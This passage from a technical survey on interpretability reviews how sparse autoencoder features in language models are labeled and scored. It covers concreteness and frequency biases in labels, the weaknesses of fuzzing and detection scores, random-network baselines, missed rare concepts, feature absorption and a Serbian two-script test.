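Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a token list cannot easily describe a feature that tracks something wordless, such as position in a text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives an idea of how many features have a clear list. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring output tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features qualified in one Gemma-2 model and 26% in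 a larger one. For these features, the list was usually a good guide. In at least 88% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did.

The 24% and 26% figures depend on Liu and Deng's thresholds, and the spelling requirement penalizes tokens that share a theme but are spelled differently. Still, the share was lowest in the middle layers of the Gemma models. If the middle layers hold the most abstract features, as Zhuo and colleagues tell their explainer, then token lists are least helpful in the layers where abstract features are most common.

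### Pipelines with a restricted vocabulary

Some pipelines produce concrete labels by design. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, labeled features in the image generator Stable Diffusion without using a language model. They generated images from 40,000 prompts and ran software that outlines and names the objects in each image. They then labeled each feature with a list of the objects whose outlines matched the region where it was active, counting a match when the overlap covered more than half of the combined area.

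Tinaz and colleagues had good reasons to label features with lists of objects instead of using a language model. A language model can introduce mistakes into a label, including objects that aren't in the picture, and small changes to the prompt can change the result. Running one over many images is also expensive. But their pipeline can return only the names of things that the software can outline, so it is clear without measurement that its labels are biased toward the concrete. A list of objects can't express that a feature makes a picture look like a cartoon, for example. When they wanted to change the style of images, they had to look at the images that most activated a feature as well as its list.

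A restricted vocabulary can still describe abstract patterns. Boggust and colleagues designed a small formal language for labels, called semantic regexes, in which the explainer must state how abstract the pattern is. A *symbol* is an exact string, such as "color". A *lexeme* covers the forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A *field* covers a category, so the field for color includes "red" and "blue". The explainer can combine these and limit them to a context, for instance to match "Green Party" but not "green apple". For the coffee feature, it would have to choose between the string "coff" and the category of coffee, whereas the phrase "references to coffee" could mean either.

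In tests on features from GPT-2 and Gemma-2, these labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 for Neuronpedia's five-example method and 139 for its 20-example method. They were also more consistent: when the explainer labeled the same feature again from a different sample of examples, it wrote an identical label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the five-example method and 0% for the 20-example method. Identical wording is a strict test, since two ordinary labels can mean the same thing in different words.

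Boggust and colleagues also gave 24 AI experts only a feature's label and asked them to write phrases that would activate the feature and one that narrowly would not. On 9 of 12 features, the experts did at least as well with the formal label as with the 20-example one. One natural-language label described a time "in the 'p.m.' format", which one participant took to mean any time in the evening. The formal label required the string "p.m.", and everyone included it.

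The formal labels can also be too broad. One used the field "musician" for a feature that responds to famous names such as Taylor Swift, which wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it. The accuracy figures combine features of every kind, so they don't show whether abstract features got better labels.

### Training the explainer on the feature's response

The methods so far change what the explainer reads or how it writes, but they don't check a label before storing it. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into training. Its explainer receives the feature's direction, added to its own activations, instead of a set of passages. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and a second model writes sample texts to fit each one. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any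 of those texts. The explainer is then trained to prefer the best candidate over a plausible one that scored clearly lower. This process runs twice, with the improved explainer writing the candidates for the second round.

The version trained to copy existing labels was the weakest. The first round of preference training raised its score on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test by about 20 percentage points. For one layer of a Gemma-2 model, texts written from the final labels activated the right feature 46% of the time, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Much of that gain doesn't require the training, since labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from examples reached 40%. Across the six layers tested, switching to Claude's labels gave between a quarter and nine tenths of the trained labels' improvement over the default labels.

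Most of their examples of bad labels go against the idea that explainers are too concrete. One feature responds to code in the programming language Dart, but Neuronpedia labeled it "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". Another responds to film titles that contain the word "Hates", but GPT-5 labeled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", a grammatical category far more abstract than the real trigger. Sample texts written from either label did not activate the corresponding feature.

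Vague labels also tend to resemble one another. He and colleagues looked for features that point in quite different directions but have very similar labels. By their measure, the rate of such collisions was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for their own.

However, the training could overcorrect. The score is the highest activation from any sample text, so a label can get the top score by naming only the feature's strongest trigger. For the invented feature above, "courts overturning rulings" would reliably produce a text that activates the feature at close to 9.8, while "reversing an earlier decision" might produce only texts about councils and changed minds, which would score lower. The preference training would then push the explainer toward the same narrow label that top examples encourage. Also rewarding labels for covering weaker activations would reduce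 this pressure.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a different approach that could help with this. Their system proposes competing explanations for a feature, writes prompts to tell them apart, and revises the explanations based on the results. For the invented feature, it could test a reversed decision with no court and a court hearing with no reversal. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report better explanations than a single request produces, on Gemma-2 models among others.

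### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have rated feature labels for frequency or concreteness against known content. The evidence consists of the remark by Zhuo and colleagues, the 23% figure from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and individual cases that go in both directions. A drift toward concrete labels is plausible for pipelines that rely on top examples, but the errors that He and colleagues report are mostly labels that were too general.

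General quality ratings don't settle whether feature labels are too concrete. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated labels without knowing who had written them, and gave one of the top two ratings to a language model's labels 79% of the time and to other people's labels 63% of the time. This result favors automatic labeling overall, but raters who like vivid labels would also approve of labels that were too concrete, and human labelers may also tend to write such labels.

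The materials for a direct test already exist. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses the standard concreteness ratings to help choose 426 nouns, including 112 abstract ones. For each noun, a Gemini model wrote everyday sentences that end with the noun and make it easy to guess. The researchers then removed the noun and recorded which SAE features were active just before the gap. They used the ratings to find features, not to judge labels, but someone could take the features that respond consistently to one noun, look up their labels and compare each label's concreteness with the noun's.

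Such a test would still give less certain results than an injection experiment, because a feature active just before "justice" might respond to law in general, or to the end of a riddle. The noun would be only a good guess at the right label.

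## How labels are scored, and which errors the scores miss

Nobody knows the right label for a feature, so researchers judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. They give the label and some passages to a language model, called the scorer, and compare its predictions with the feature's recorded activations. A label that names something too common or too concrete should predict worse than the right one. How much the score drops depends on which passages the researchers test and how they average the results.

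### The three standard scores

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over every token in the test. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 means there is no such relation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol that uses ten text fragments, five on which the feature is highly active and five random ones. This mixture is called top-and-random sampling.

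In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the right tokens are marked. For a feature that responds to reversed decisions, marking "overturned" in "Judges overturned the ban on Friday" would be right, and marking "Friday" would be wrong.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing partly to save money. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each costs about $590 with detection, $680 with fuzzing and at least $3,600 with simulation. They recommend using more than one score, because a label that names the right tokens but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. When they asked people to rate 81 labels, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection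 scores.

### Labels that are too broad

Suppose the feature for reversed decisions is active on 1 passage in 10,000, and an explainer labels it "people making decisions". The label fits every passage that activates the feature, but it also fits 1% of the rest. A detection test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages would hardly reveal that the label is too broad. A scorer that applied the label perfectly would get all the active passages right and, on average, 99 of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of 99.5%.

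A million passages of ordinary text would give a very different result. The label would fit the 100 passages that activate the feature and 9,999 that don't, so only about 1% of its matches would be right. The two calculations differ because only one of them includes how rare the feature is:

balanced accuracy = (s + 1 − f) / 2

precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

In these formulas, s is the share of active passages that the label fits, f is the share of inactive passages that it fits, and π is the share of all passages that activate the feature. Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. As π shrinks, precision falls toward zero while balanced accuracy stays the same. The example's π is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a typical SAE feature below 0.01%.

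A balanced test can therefore miss a severe frequency bias. In the example, the label describes content about a hundred times as common as the content that activates the feature, yet it loses only half a percentage point. "People making decisions" is about as abstract as "reversing an earlier decision", so the error isn't a concreteness bias.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran into this problem when trying to replace part of a small model with labels. They used a model similar to an SAE, with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters read each label and predicted whether the feature was active, and they fed the predictions back into the small model. When a feature was inactive, the prediction was right only about 80% of the time. They point out that even 99% accuracy on inactive features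 would give roughly 320 active features instead of 32. By the same arithmetic, 80% accuracy would give about 6,500 active features.

Paulo and Belrose then adjusted the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. The small model still did only slightly better than if they had replaced the component's entire output with zeros. They blame labels that are not specific enough, although a stronger scorer might have made better use of the same labels.

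Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether scores fall, as they should, when a concept is made too broad. They paired units of vision and language models with matching concepts, then doubled the number of inputs each concept applied to by adding random ones. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably in only 54% of cases and correlation with top-and-random sampling in 60%, while correlation over a uniform sample of inputs fell in 99.9%. The failing scores did worst on rarely active units, the kind SAE training produces. For the reversal feature, doubling would add 100 wrong passages in a million. This would lower precision from 100% to 50%, but balanced accuracy only to 99.995%.

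### Labels that are too narrow

By contrast, the label "courts overturning rulings" is too narrow. Suppose it fits a tenth of the passages that activate the reversal feature, including all of the strongest ones, and none of the passages that don't activate it. Its balanced accuracy is 55% if the testers draw active passages at random, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, but 100% if they use only the strongest active passages.

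| Label | Balanced accuracy, random active passages | Balanced accuracy, strongest passages only | Precision in ordinary text | Share of active passages it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reversing an earlier decision" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "people making decisions" | 99.5% | 99.5% | 1% | 100% |
| "courts overturning rulings" | 55% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The labels that Paulo and colleagues generated from top-activating examples had this fault, although they were better than others at ruling out inactive passages. Paulo and colleagues warn that a test using only the strongest passages would not reveal the fault. Such a test could also miss any drift toward concrete labels caused by top examples, because it would repeat the selection that produced the label.

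Writing new test passages from the label, as He and colleagues did to train their explainer, doesn't solve this. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favor labels that are too specific. The tests do catch labels too vague to yield passages containing the real trigger, which may be why so many of the errors He and colleagues report are overly vague labels.

### High scores without reading the label

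A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2. Most of the active passages had been cropped so that the strongest token was in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

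Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. The rule's accuracy drops to 88.0% when the marks on the inactive passages are placed randomly. Chen found no sign that the scorers relied on the middle token, but only 16 test items per scorer could have revealed such reliance. The result means that 84% on this test is weak evidence that the labels are good, but it doesn't mean that they are bad.

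The remedy is to also score each feature with another feature's label. Chen did this for simulation, using passages cut at random points so that position did not help predict activation. One commercial scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels clearly carried information, but a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained.

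Scores for individual features are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. When they changed only the random draw of examples, this share was about zero for simulation and at most 0.35 for detection and fuzzing. When they changed only the wording of the labels, it was above 0.8 for simulation and detection but about 0.25 for fuzzing. A researcher testing whether abstract features get worse labels would need to average over many features, since a single feature's score depends so much on chance and, in fuzzing, on wording.

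*DECODE* (2026) notes that explainers have different priors and linguistic biases, and often write contradictory labels for the same feature. If the scorer shares the explainer's biases, it may interpret a misleading label the same way the explainer does. The label would then score well but still mislead a person.

### Random networks with good scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether label scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on several layers of five versions of the model:

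- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at "step 0", with the random weights it had before training;
- a re-randomized model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the weights in each part of the trained model;
- a similar model that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input and output;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

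They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the labels. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve for fuzzing, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The pattern also held in smaller checks with ten times as much SAE training data and with other SAE settings. Good average scores therefore don't show that the features reflect anything the model learned. They may not show that the labels are specific either, since Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores on this measure also often don't drop when a concept becomes too broad.

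A random network can get good scores because it still converts the same token into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that token. One feature in the step-0 model responds to "papers" and has a label that matches. The control removes this consistency, which explains its poor scores. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve patterns already present in text or make them easier for an SAE to separate. They found some support for both in toy models but did not determine which matters more.

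Some of the sample labels for random networks are too abstract. One feature's three strongest passages mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The active token in each is "Stark", but the label describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. The explainer also received other passages, and the label may fit some of them. But it resembles the errors that He and colleagues found, in which an explainer described a literal trigger as a grammatical or topical category.

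Other evidence suggests that the scores can distinguish trained models from random ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained one-layer model with a random one, and the scores separated them well. The random model had many features for single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues found a similar gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Their larger models also had larger SAE dictionaries, so it isn't clear that model size itself narrowed the gap. Heap and colleagues suspect that features in a larger dictionary are more specific and so easier to classify. They don't argue that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, only that average scores can fail to show the difference.

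### Token distribution entropy

To look for the missing difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. They took the top-activating examples that the explainer had seen and added up the feature's activation on each distinct token. If Aₜ is the total for token t, then

pₜ = Aₜ / (sum of A over all tokens)

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

H is the token distribution entropy in bits, and p is a token's share of the feature's total activation. If a feature is active only on "papers", that token's p is 1 and H is 0. Suppose another feature has a total activation of 8 on "overturned", 4 on "scrapped" and 4 on "reversed". The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

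In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later features depend less on particular words. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The random networks' features were therefore simpler, mostly responding to one token or a few, yet they received similar scores.

Heap and colleagues caution that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness. It measures how many tokens a feature responds to, not whether they have anything in common. Their control had high entropy in every layer, although its features had no consistent meaning. A feature split evenly among "paper", "Paper", "papers" and "PAPERS" would have an entropy of 2 bits, more than the reversal feature above. Zhuo and colleagues' feature for "<=" in a binary search would have an entropy of about zero, despite its abstract role. Calculating entropy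 from top examples can also lower it, since the strongest passages may all contain "overturned" even if the feature responds to many other words.

In the random networks, features with higher entropy, which spread over more tokens, tended to have lower fuzzing scores. The relation was weaker in the trained model, where some high-entropy features also had high scores, so explainers can describe some widely spread features well. Still, someone who kept only the highest-scoring features would tend to keep those tied to a single word. The labels they kept might all be accurate and yet give a distorted picture of what the model represents.

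### Harder tests

Researchers can make a small test stricter by choosing hard negatives, which are inactive passages that nearly fit the label. Of 100 random inactive passages, about one would fit "people making decisions". If the tester chose 100 inactive passages about decisions, the label would fit all of them and its balanced accuracy would drop from 99.5% to 50%. The right label would still score 100%. Paulo and Belrose suggest contrasting very similar features when writing labels, and passages that activate only one of two such features would also make good hard negatives for the other. Because the tester has picked difficult cases, the score would not estimate precision in ordinary text.

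Hard negatives can expose labels that are too broad, but exposing labels that are too narrow requires passages that activate the feature more weakly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) includes such passages in a test called DAME. The scorer reads the label and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and has to rank them by activation. The narrow label "courts overturning rulings" would give the scorer no reason to rank the passage about the council's bypass above an unrelated sentence.

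Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 artificial features by swapping strong and moderate activations in the description while leaving the set of active inputs unchanged. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no scores similar to fuzzing did so for at most 22. Across more than 600 SAEs, labels for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation gave a perfect order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it affects the features an analyst is most likely to see.

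Agents can choose such tests for each feature. *SAGE* (2025) describes a system that, like the one Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built, revises several candidate labels after testing them on the SAE. Neither system can test a label it hasn't generated.

All of these tests concern what activates a feature. Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues also introduced, tests whether the label describes the feature's effect:

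score = average log P(label | text written with the feature altered) − average log P(label | ordinary text)

P is the probability that a scorer assigns to the label after reading the text. Intervention scoring would catch a wrong label such as "business competition" on a feature that makes the model write about war. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which would be expected if some of them resemble the feature for words about reputation.

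A label can also be right about what triggers a feature but mislead readers about the feature's importance. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Fifteen SAE features each responded strongly to a particular name. Removing one weakened the model's preference for the right answer, but the model still chose correctly 98% of the time with all fifteen removed. Features that were more selective for a name tended to have less effect on the answer (a correlation of −0.56). The study covers one small model on one task, but it shows how a label such as "mentions of Anna" could pass every input test and still explain little about how the model finds the answer.

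Causal tests can mislead too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. They trace this to a few extremely large activation values, which each SAE rebuilds from a different set of features. When they removed the main direction of those values before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. Without such a correction, a label could describe a feature that has a large measured effect but exists in only one SAE.

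## Rare concepts: missing features and labels that stop holding

An explainer can only label features that the SAE has found, so some rare concepts never get a label. Other concepts have a feature with a reasonable label, but the feature does not activate on some of the text that the label describes.

### Why a rare concept may get no feature

Training adjusts an SAE to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the tokens in its training text:

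loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

As before, x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. Every feature direction has length 1, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes active features.

Suppose a concept adds a component of length a to the activation wherever it appears, and no existing feature covers any of that component. Without a new feature, the error is a². With one, the lowest loss comes at a strength of a − λ/2, and the difference between the two losses is

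saving per use = (a − λ/2)²

If a = 3 and λ = 2, the loss is 9 without the feature and 5 with it, so each use saves 4. Because training minimizes an average over tokens, the value of a place in the dictionary also depends on p, the share of tokens on which the concept appears:

value of a place = p × saving per use

Suppose a "dog" feature and a feature for a small London borough each lower the loss by 4 on every token where their concept comes up. If dogs come up once in 10,000 tokens and the borough once in 10 million, the dog feature lowers the average loss by 0.0004 and the borough feature by 0.0000004. When there is room for only one of them, the borough feature would have to lower the loss a thousand times as much per use to be equally useful. It will probably lower it less, because a feature for London already covers part of what the borough feature would add.

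The loss has no term for concreteness, so learning a feature for an abstract concept should reduce it as much as learning one for a concrete concept, if the two concepts are equally common and add equally large components.

Rare features are also slow to learn, as Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. They derive a training rule under which rare and common features are learned at the same local rate. On artificial data with known features, their system detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. On activations from a Gemma-2 model, it matched standard SAEs on a test of how well single features detect concepts, after about 6 million training tokens instead of 8 billion. The Gemma test didn't single out rare concepts, and the system also changes how an SAE computes which features are active, so the rule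 for rare features may explain only part of the reduction in training tokens.

An SAE can fail to learn a feature for a rare concept even when the concept is easy to see. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE for bird photographs that learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts. Very few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed them.

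### Concept frequency in a large dictionary

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured how feature coverage depends on concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

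They then looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts from each category. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it, took the five most active features and had Sonnet label them. A person judged whether any label specifically identified the concept. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features in use. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion features in use to have a 50% chance of containing a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

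This method can't fully separate missing features from bad labels. If a feature responded only to the borough of Barking but had the label "places in east London", the borough would count as missing. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's training text, so the results don't show whether a concept's rarity affected how the model represented it or only whether the SAE learned a feature for it.

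All four categories consist mainly of physical things and places, so the study doesn't show whether abstract concepts need to be more common than concrete ones to get a feature. Some abstract concepts do get one. For example, one Sonnet feature responds to misspelled variable names, division by zero and other errors in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

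When a concept has no feature of its own, the SAE may still represent it with a combination of others. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state, which together would identify New York City. A rarely mentioned London borough might similarly be represented only by features labeled "London" and "suburbs". Both labels would be accurate, but a reader would infer a more common concept than the one represented. This frequency bias comes from the dictionary, so a better explainer could not remove it.

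Larger dictionaries cover more rare concepts, but a feature's frequency is still linked to its reproducibility. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAEs should find the same features in every training run, reports that this link grew stronger as dictionaries expanded. An auditor may therefore find a feature for a rare concept in one SAE but not in another.

### Training an SAE on one subject

Researchers can make the rare concept more common in the training text instead of adding places to the dictionary. If a concept appears once in 10 million tokens of general text but once in 10,000 tokens of physics text, training on physics text makes its feature a thousand times as valuable in the calculation above. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, call an SAE trained this way a specialized SAE.

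They began with about 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched a general web corpus for passages with similar meaning. The search returned 13.9 million tokens, which they used to further train an existing 16,384-feature SAE for an early Gemma model. To estimate coverage, they counted a token if it was among the ten that some feature made most likely in the model's output. The specialized SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE given the same extra training on the whole corpus.

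A second change puts more weight on passages that the SAE reconstructs badly. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over N passages, while the *tilted* version minimizes

(1/t) × log[(1/N) Σ exp(t × lossᵢ)]

where a larger t puts more weight on the worst cases. Suppose 999 passages have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. In ordinary training, the bad passage has a thousandth of the total weight. With t = 2, it has about 75%. Muhamed and colleagues used a t of 500 or more, which makes the worst passage in each batch count for almost everything. This raised the share of features devoted to rare tokens, although a badly reconstructed passage may also just be garbled text.

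The explanations changed less than the coverage did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature from its ten top-activating examples, then used it to predict which of ten new passages would activate the feature. Specialization alone did not make the explanations more predictive than the comparison SAE's, but adding the tilt did.

Muhamed and colleagues think the tilt helps because it produces broader features, which are easier to explain. In a small test on children's stories, the explanation for one tilted feature listed children's stories, simple narratives and basic concepts in children's literature, which fits nearly every text in that dataset. Another tilted feature responded only to the word "an" when it introduced something new. In the physics test, half of the ten passages activated the feature. A balanced test like this barely penalizes labels that are too broad, so the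 higher scores don't show that the explanations became more specific.

The 17 sample explanations from the physics SAEs also name no specific physics ideas, such as superconductivity. They cover active features from the start of each dictionary, and most describe commas, digits, citations or mathematical notation. One feature responded to punctuation before specialization and to the word "by" before a variable or parameter afterward. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates that covering rare tokens doesn't guarantee labels that name rare concepts.

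Specialized features can still be useful without labels. Muhamed and colleagues took a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on only male professors and female nurses, and removed the features that made it rely on gender. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with a specialized one. They chose which features to remove by measuring their effects, so the specialized SAE's advantage didn't depend on labels. That advantage almost disappeared after they retrained the classifier, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%.

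### General features with gaps

A larger dictionary can also replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. The "San Francisco" feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, even if punctuation is the category the model uses. An explainer could label all three features correctly and still leave out the more abstract concept.

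In *feature absorption*, the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once another feature specializes in that name. The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of a "female name" component and a "Lily" component, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. If each component has its own feature, the penalty is 2λ. If the "Lily" feature points along the sum instead, it can reconstruct the whole activation alone with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents the general result, which it credits to Chanin and colleagues, that absorption lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. It also reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35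 across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

Absorption can make a general feature miss a special case only if that case has its own feature, and common cases are the most likely to have one. Absorption should therefore mostly affect familiar examples. A feature labeled "female names" could miss "Lily" but respond to "Philippa", so its label would fail on the more common name. Some researchers are trying to prevent this during training. *C²R* (2026), for example, adds a penalty on features that share the same content.

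Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for gaps without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new passages activated the feature. In a Gemma-2 SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new passages seem to have been similar enough to the real ones. People who didn't know which passages were which rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

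In seven types of SAE, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Within the million-feature SAE, however, sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature was active (−0.06). This may not hold for rare features, because Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. That rule, along with a check that shortened passages still activated the feature, removed 79% of the features they sampled.

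In early trials, Tian and colleagues also added automatic labels to the prompt, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They blame labels that were too general or imprecise, which is consistent with many of the errors that He and colleagues reported.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

Karne asked whether a feature whose label describes content still responds when that content appears in a rarer language or script. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The two versions of a sentence have the same words, grammar and meaning.

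The study uses 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, drawn from news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase for each language, and native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases, leaving 96% of the English ones unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian ones. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length, then ran all the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token.

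Karne first compared the whole sets of active features, using their Jaccard overlap:

overlap = features active on both texts / features active on either

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences. If each text activates 20 features, that is about 11 shared features instead of 5. The two Serbian scripts had an overlap of 0.73, or about 17 shared features. Many features therefore activate for the same meaning across languages, so labels about content are reasonable in principle.

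The test of individual features had four steps:

1. Find features that are active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase.
2. Get their labels from Neuronpedia, which offers them for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.
3. Have a Claude model sort the labels, and keep only those that describe content rather than spelling, script or language.
4. Check whether each feature is also active on the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the two Serbian versions of the sentence.

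Each feature and the sentence that activated it form a pair. The miss rate for a version, such as Serbian Cyrillic, is

miss rate = pairs in which the feature is inactive on that version / all pairs

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
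| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases and 30.1% of the Serbian sentences, averaged over Latin and Cyrillic script. They missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). One feature labeled "political leaders" was active on a sentence about Hu's advice to developing countries in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The features were still selective at this layer, as they were inactive on about 95% of the unrelated sentences.

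Smaller Gemma-3 models showed a similar pattern. In the deepest layer tested in the 1-billion-parameter model, the miss rate was 5.9% for English paraphrases and 53.8% for Serbian. Karne did not repeat this part of the study on another model family.

### How large the gap is, and why it exists

The fourfold gap between English and Serbian is probably an overestimate. Features were tested only if they were active on the English original, which favored features that respond partly to English wording and were therefore likely to respond to the English paraphrase too. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. At layer 53, the miss rate for Serbian is about twice the rate for the Russian originals, compared with four times the rate for English. Even the Russian comparison favors Russian, because the selection required activity on a Russian paraphrase. The gap between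 the two Serbian scripts is more reliable, since neither script was used in the selection.

A feature counted as a miss may still have been active earlier in the sentence, because the study recorded only the last token. A feature for political leaders might respond to a name near the start and be inactive by the end. This could inflate the gap between languages if word order differs between translations. It is less likely to explain the gap between scripts, where the word order is identical.

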